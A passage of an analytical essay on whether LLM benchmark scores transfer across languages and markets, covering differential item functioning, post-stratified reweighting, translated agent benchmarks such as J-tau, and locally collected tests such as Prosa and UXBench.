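| Social sciences | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Business | 18.0% | 32.6% |
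| Medicine | 5.4% | 25.9% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.4% | 45.1% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of −0.6, whereas they would rise and fall together if DIF measured cultural content. Six subject areas are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Dhar and colleagues also found significant DIF in 48.3% of the translated school mathematics problems they tested, which need little cultural knowledge.

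A question about the US Supreme Court is just as American in Chinese as in English. If models answer it equally well in both languages, its difficulty doesn't change and it shows no differential item functioning (DIF). Comparing languages can find a bad translation, or a fact that models recall in only one language, but it could fail to flag any question in a test made up entirely of American history.

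The choice of anchors is another weakness. If a poor translation made most of the questions harder by a similar amount, the anchors would become harder too, and the correction would hide the problem. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might understand a clumsy translation without difficulty.

### Comparing groups of models on user queries

Measuring differential item functioning (DIF) between languages requires two versions of every question, and user queries come in only one. Researchers could translate them, but the translation would often be a different task. For example, translating a request for a New Year message to one's boss into English would no longer test whether a model can write a suitable greeting in Chinese, and an English speaker might never make the request.

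The original form of DIF can avoid this problem because it compares groups of test-takers on the same question. The groups could be models from Chinese developers and models from elsewhere. If a query is harder for the non-Chinese models than for Chinese models of equal overall ability, it may depend on something that the Chinese models tend to know or do better.

*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) compared Chinese and Western models on reading comprehension and found that the Chinese models were more accurate in Mandarin. The study compared averages, so it can't show which questions accounted for the difference.

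In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured DIF for individual questions in five English benchmarks, comparing five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). They then kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, preserving its mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

The overall rankings hardly changed, but many close results did. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. With random halves of the same benchmarks, only 11% to 25% of such pairs did. On the fifth benchmark, removing the questions with the most DIF made no more difference than removing questions at random. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

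Close results are common on UXBench too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro are within one point of each other on UX Eval, so their order could easily depend on a few types of query. DIF is less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, unless it affects a very large number of queries.

Neither study grouped models by country to examine individual user queries, so what follows is a proposal. Researchers would start with the reward model's verdict of good or bad on every model's answer to every query. They would then add one term to the Rasch model:

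P(good answer) = σ(ability − difficulty + d × g).

Here g is 1 for a Chinese-developed model and 0 for any other, and each query has its own value of d. A positive d means Chinese models do better on the query than their overall ability explains. Suppose two models, one Chinese and one American, both have an ability of −1, and a query about hospital departments has a difficulty of 0. If the query's d is 1.5, the Chinese model gives a good answer 62% of the time and the American model 27%.

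The anchors would again need to be chosen carefully. If ability were estimated from all the queries, and the local half were one logit easier for Chinese models, those models would appear about half a logit more able than they are. The local queries would then show a d of about 0.5 and the neutral ones about −0.5, as if the neutral queries were biased against Chinese models. If every query favoured Chinese models equally, none would show DIF. One solution is to anchor on queries that people have labelled as neutral, such as algebra problems.

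A single ability score may also be too crude. If Chinese models were better at writing and worse at mathematics, they would have an advantage on every writing request, including those with no connection to China. Zheng and Yang therefore accounted for many separate dimensions of performance before looking for differences between model families.

The biggest practical problem is that UXBench has results for only 26 models, while Zheng and Yang started with at least 1,800 for each benchmark. Suppose 13 of the 26 were Chinese and, on one query, the true success rates were 62% for the Chinese models and 27% for the others. The 35-point difference would have a standard error of about 18 points, so even an effect this large would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 4,900 queries, about 245 would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance.

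Testing groups of queries would be more realistic. People could label the queries as local or neutral, and researchers could then check whether the Chinese models' advantage was larger on the local ones. Several hundred queries of each kind would make the estimate much steadier, although the result would still depend on which models were included.

### Does a flagged query reflect skill or unfairness?

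A flag means that two groups of models performed differently, possibly for reasons unrelated to culture. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the same Mistral model that differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761 on a set of English reasoning questions. But on one task about humorous misspellings of names, one version was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Despite their similar overall accuracy, the two versions tended to pick different letters.

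User queries have no lettered options, but models have other tendencies that could produce a flag, such as writing long answers or adding warnings. The grader could also produce one. If UXBench's reward model gives low scores to the way GPT models explain a mistake, queries that invite such an explanation will appear to favour Chinese models. Repeating the analysis with a different grader would show which flags depend on the reward model. Researchers could also mix the flagged queries with unflagged ones of similar difficulty, and ask people to label each query as local or not without knowing which were flagged. If people called both kinds local equally often, culture would be an unlikely cause of the flags.

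Even a query flagged because of local knowledge isn't necessarily faulty. Zheng and Yang similarly write that a large difference between families on their measure does not indicate "item unfairness". In human testing, a question is unfair if it favours one group for a reason unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball may be unfair to pupils who have never seen a game, since the exam isn't supposed to test knowledge of sport.

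An assistant used in China should be able to tell users which hospital department treats dizziness. If foreign models fail that query more often, they are less helpful to the person who asked it, and removing the query would make the test less accurate for users in China. The same query would be unfair in a test of general medical knowledge, because a model could answer medical questions about dizziness correctly and still fail this one for lack of information about how Chinese hospitals are organised.

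## Can a score from one market be used in another?

A question about which Chinese hospital department treats dizziness belongs in a test for users in China, but users in Brazil will rarely ask it. A single published average gives a buyer in Brazil no way to allow for this. If the test's designers also publish a score for each type of query, anyone can recombine those scores in another market's proportions:

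score in a market = sum over all types of (the type's share of that market's queries × the model's score on that type).

The shares add up to 1. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and pollsters use it when their sample has too few young people.

### When reweighting changes the ranking

In an invented example, model A answers 70% of China-specific queries and 60% of all others well, while model B answers 50% and 68% well. If China-specific queries make up a share p of a market's queries, A scores 60 + 10p and B scores 68 − 18p. The scores are equal when 28p = 8, so A scores higher only in markets where more than about 29% of queries are China-specific.

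| China-specific share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| 29% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 59.0% |

The calculation requires a label on every query and enough queries of each type. Suppose only 50 of a test's 1,000 queries are China-specific, and a buyer wants A's score for a market where half of all queries are. Those 50 queries then count for half the score, and the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. With 500 queries of each type, it would be about 3 points.

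English-centred collections have the same problem. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 11 in Chinese, or 1.8%, although Chinese speakers make up an estimated 19.4% of internet users. Matching that share of users would mean counting each of the 11 conversations more than ten times.

The buyer also has to know what share of queries each category makes up in the new market. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) sorted 10,000 user instructions in each of six languages, including Chinese and English, by task. Writing accounted for 30% to 45% in every language and mathematics for 3% to 7%. Programming varied more, from 6% in German to 17% in Russian. Reweighting by task alone would therefore change many scores only slightly. But these categories don't separate local queries from general ones, since a New Year message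 to a Chinese boss and a funny birthday message both count as writing.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) comes closer to what a buyer needs, because it looks for Australian contexts in WildChat conversations from users in Australia. On 100 randomly chosen conversations, a model's labels agreed fairly well with people's (kappa = 0.72). Researchers could try the same with users in Singapore or Taiwan.

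Each topic's share of queries also depends on which users the researchers reach. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that programming and technology took up more of men's conversations than women's in Brazil, by between 3 and 11 percentage points. A sample made up mostly of male early users would give programming more weight than it has among the wider public.

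Weighting every subject equally is not a safe default when each subject's share of user queries is unknown. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI system that knows certain points on a line of possible tasks and makes larger errors in the gaps between them. Users run into wide gaps more often because wide gaps contain more tasks. If the known points lie at random, a test with one question per gap gives an average squared error half as large as the one users experience. This theoretical result applies to an equally weighted test only if models are weakest on the types of query that users send most.

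### What reweighting can't fix

Reweighting assumes that a model does equally well on a given type of query wherever the queries come from. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption when it defines a deployment-weighted score in which only the mix of queries changes. A broad type such as medicine is unlikely to meet the assumption, and splitting it into narrower types leaves fewer queries in each.

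Reweighting a test cannot produce a score for a type of query that the test lacks. Suppose 20% of queries in Brazil are about Brazilian institutions, a Chinese test has none of these, and a model scores 60% on the other types after reweighting. Its score in Brazil could be from 48%, if it fails every query about those institutions, to 68%, if it answers them all well. Two models would have to differ by more than 25 points on the shared types before a buyer could be sure which was better in Brazil.

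Selection within a type is just as hard to undo. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw user feedback and 83% after correction, because people are much more likely to react when something goes wrong. UX Eval is a more extreme case because it is built entirely from disliked answers, and changing its mix of subjects wouldn't correct that bias.

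Each score still reflects the grader's preferences after reweighting, so a buyer in another market would also need to grade the answers again.

### Translating an existing test

When a test lacks the right queries, the cheapest fix is to translate another test. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works by giving 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the tests agreed in ranking the models. A correlation of 0.89 means that two tests order about 19 of every 20 pairs of models the same way, and 0.51 means about three in four.

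| Local test | Rank correlation with translated MMLU | Top-five models in common |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 |
| Estonian exams from another collection | 0.72 | 3 |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

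The Danish result is surprisingly high given that about 95% of that test's questions are culturally sensitive. Some of the agreement must come from the wide range of model sizes, from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, because almost any test will rank the largest models above the smallest. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped to predict the local one after allowing for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four tests, less reliably for the Danish test and the smaller Estonian one, and not detectably for the Swedish facts test. The format of the Swedish facts test may be part of the reason, since it was the only one without multiple-choice options.

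For a buyer choosing among leading models, the overlap between two benchmarks' top fives may matter more than their overall correlation. Only three of the five best models on the Danish test were also in the top five on translated MMLU.

Similar evidence exists for Chinese. *The Bitter Lesson* compared 30 models' benchmark scores with their ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, the exam benchmark written in Chinese, and 0.47 to 0.49 for two Chinese translations of MMLU. But it was 0.82 for a machine-translated set of science questions. A test's content therefore seems to matter more than whether it was originally written in Chinese, at least for agreement with Arena.

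Translation quality also affects scores. *MultiLoKo* (2025) has 500 locally relevant questions for each of 31 languages, with human translations. Replacing those with machine translations lowered every model's average score, by between 2% and 34%. Because the drop varies so much between models, it could easily change their ranking.

### When the test itself breaks

Translation can cause more trouble in tests where an assistant has to act. In tau-bench, an English test of customer service, the assistant talks to a simulated customer and uses tools such as a database of orders. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted tau-bench for Japan in *J-tau*. They translated it with a language model, replaced American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones, converted dollars to yen and had experts review the text. They also repaired tasks that were impossible or had no single right outcome.

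For comparison, they made another Japanese version with a mainly automatic translation process that Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) had developed for *SEATauBench*, a version of the same test for Southeast Asia. Two models attempted each of the 114 retail tasks three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged what had caused each failure:

| Model and version | Succeeded | Assistant at fault | Simulated customer at fault | Test framework at fault |
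|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, localised | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, machine-translated | 256 | 18 | 14 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, localised | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, machine-translated | 236 | 36 | 14 | 56 |

With machine translation, the test framework caused about 16% of all attempts to fail, compared with less than 2% in the localised version. This was mainly because the assistant read tool descriptions in Japanese, but the tools accepted only English inputs. The database also stored customers' names in English, while the simulated customer gave them in Japanese script. A failed search for an order would then count against the assistant.

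The choice of version also reversed the ranking. Qwen had 12 more successes than GLM in the localised version and 20 fewer in the machine-translated one. Chance could explain part of this, since the attempts repeat the same tasks.

The machine-translated version also lacked the repairs to faulty tasks, so translation may not explain every extra failure. But the airline tasks lacked those repairs too, and the framework caused only seven failures there for GLM and four for Qwen. Yano and colleagues also found little difference in telecoms. The effect of translation seems to depend on how often a task requires matching a translated word to an English record. A request for a New Year message involves no database, so its translation could sound unnatural without causing this kind of failure.

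### Do English results survive localisation?

J-tau's telecoms tasks needed no repairs, so 11 models can be compared directly on them in English and Japanese. The published scores give a rank correlation of 0.85 between the languages. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from sixth in English to third in Japanese, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from fourth to seventh. The English ranking would have predicted the Japanese ranks of the weakest models reasonably well, but those of the models in the middle less well.

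Even a large drop in score may not reflect how well a model handles Japanese. On the retail tasks that needed no repairs, Kimi-K3 scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese. Yano and colleagues found that an instruction to use JSON, a data format for software, affected the model more in Japanese, where it sometimes sent customers JSON instead of a normal reply. They plan to remove the instruction.

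Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out which part of localisation causes the losses by changing one part at a time. They tested three models in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino:

| What was in the local language | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (English throughout) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions (two models only) | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, policies and database | 51% |

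Changing only the conversation made almost no difference on average. In the last setting, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin.

Kimi-K2.5 came first both in English, with 75%, and in the last setting, with 61%, but the relative difficulty of the services changed. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best service in English (59%) and its worst after localisation (25%), so a shop that chose it for its English retail score would be disappointed.

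Nguyen and colleagues also found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between success in English and success in each of the other languages. For consistency across repeated attempts, the correlations were only 0.49 to 0.88. Each correlation is based on nine averages (three models in three services) and combines fully and partly localised settings, so it probably overstates how well English scores predict performance in a fully local service.

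The Southeast Asian conversations are also only partly localised. Yano and colleagues point out that they keep American addresses and currencies. Native-speaker review and other checks led to 2,894 corrections, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version, so some of the 11-point loss may come from the translation.

### Collecting fresh queries

A test made from local users' own queries avoids translation, but researchers still have to select and grade them. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for Brazil, which started from 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Only 3,889 were in Portuguese, came from Brazil and met the other basic conditions, such as having at most five turns and no more than one conversation per internet address. Filters for length, duplicates, difficulty, topic and clarity reduced these to 1,355, from which the researchers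 drew 1,000 at random.

The difficulty filter removed about a third of the conversations that reached it, so Prosa, like AlignBench, leaves out many easy requests. Prosa's regional coverage is easier to check than UXBench's because the user's state is known for about 96% of conversations. The Southeast accounts for 52% of the conversations and has roughly 42% of Brazil's population.

GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, and a judge model decided whether each answer met them. The researchers then removed about a third of the criteria, including any that every model passed or every model failed. Three judge models from different companies ranked all 16 tested models in the same order. When the same judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, they agreed on as few as 7 of the 16 places.

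That agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the same judges and models to decide which criteria to remove. One filter deleted criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed. But the judges agreed on at least 14 places before any filtering, so most of the improvement came from asking narrower questions.

Agreement among judges also can't correct a bias in the criteria. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three reference answers, including its own, and then came first with 88.6%. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not check the ranking against Brazilian users' preferences. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that made two of the tested models and one of the judges. Its best model, Sabiá-4, came ninth, so there was no obvious bias in the company's favor.

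Prosa also doesn't compare its ranking with an English one, so it doesn't show whether Brazilian queries favour different models. Prosa and WildBench both take their questions from WildChat, so running the same 16 models on both, with criteria written the same way, would be a fairly clean test.

Four of Prosa's models also appear in UXBench, and their results differ sharply:

| Model | Prosa | UX Eval |
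|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.8% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 36.1% |

Both OpenAI models beat both Google models on Prosa and lose to them on UX Eval, while the order within each company stays the same. The graders could account for the whole reversal, because GPT-5.2 also came first on UX Eval's Chinese queries when it was the judge. The results therefore don't establish that Brazilians prefer OpenAI's models and Chinese users prefer Google's.

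Another option is to write new questions based on what users ask. For *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people used an assistant inside Samsung, and more than 40 employees then wrote questions based on those patterns. The public set has 1,329 questions in 12 languages, covering office tasks such as summarising, translation and data analysis. An answer passes only if OpenAI's o3 judges that it meets every requirement on a checklist, including unstated ones such as replying in the right language. No model passed 70% of the questions.

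Thirty of the 31 models tested on TRUEBench had French and Italian among their five best languages. This is probably due more to the questions than to the models' skill in French and Italian, because the questions differ between languages and those two sets may be easier. The benchmark has about 110 questions per language on average, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. TRUEBench is more useful to a company with similar office work in several countries than to one that wants to serve the general public in any of them.

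### What should a published score include?

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee unless someone can justify the link between the tested inputs and the intended use. A regulator would therefore need to know whose queries a test represents and why they resemble the queries of the people the regulator protects. A buyer needs the same information to decide how to weight the results, and a developer needs results by query type to find out what to improve.

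Hong and colleagues provide much of this for UXBench, but not the parts that matter most for use in another market:

| Information | Does UXBench provide it? |
|---|---|
| Source product | Yes, though only the project page names Yuanbao |
| Dates | Yes, January to March 2026 for the test and May 2026 for the grader's training data |
| Languages | Partly: mainly Chinese, with no shares for other languages or for Simplified and Traditional script |
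| Users' regions | No |
| Selection rule | Mostly, though the role of inferred dissatisfaction is unclear |
| Grader | Yes, including its base model, training data and error rates, and the grader itself is public |
| Results by query type | Partly: by scenario for five of the 26 models, with no separate score for China-specific queries |

The missing language figures would be easy to supply. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, reports counts for the site's most common languages. As of 7 February 2026, 89.1% of prompts were in French, 8.6% in English and 0.14% (563 prompts) in Chinese. These figures show that the site has too few Chinese prompts for a useful ranking. Regional figures are more sensitive because they could help identify users, but Prosa shows that totals for large areas are enough to reveal an imbalance.

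Hong and colleagues have released the test data for evaluation, along with the grader, so outsiders could produce the missing score for China-specific queries. They would need to label which of the 4,900 UX Eval queries are China-specific, run the models they are considering and grade the answers. A buyer in Singapore could then apply local weights, but would still have to collect questions about Singapore's housing, taxes and hospitals, and ask people there to judge the answers.
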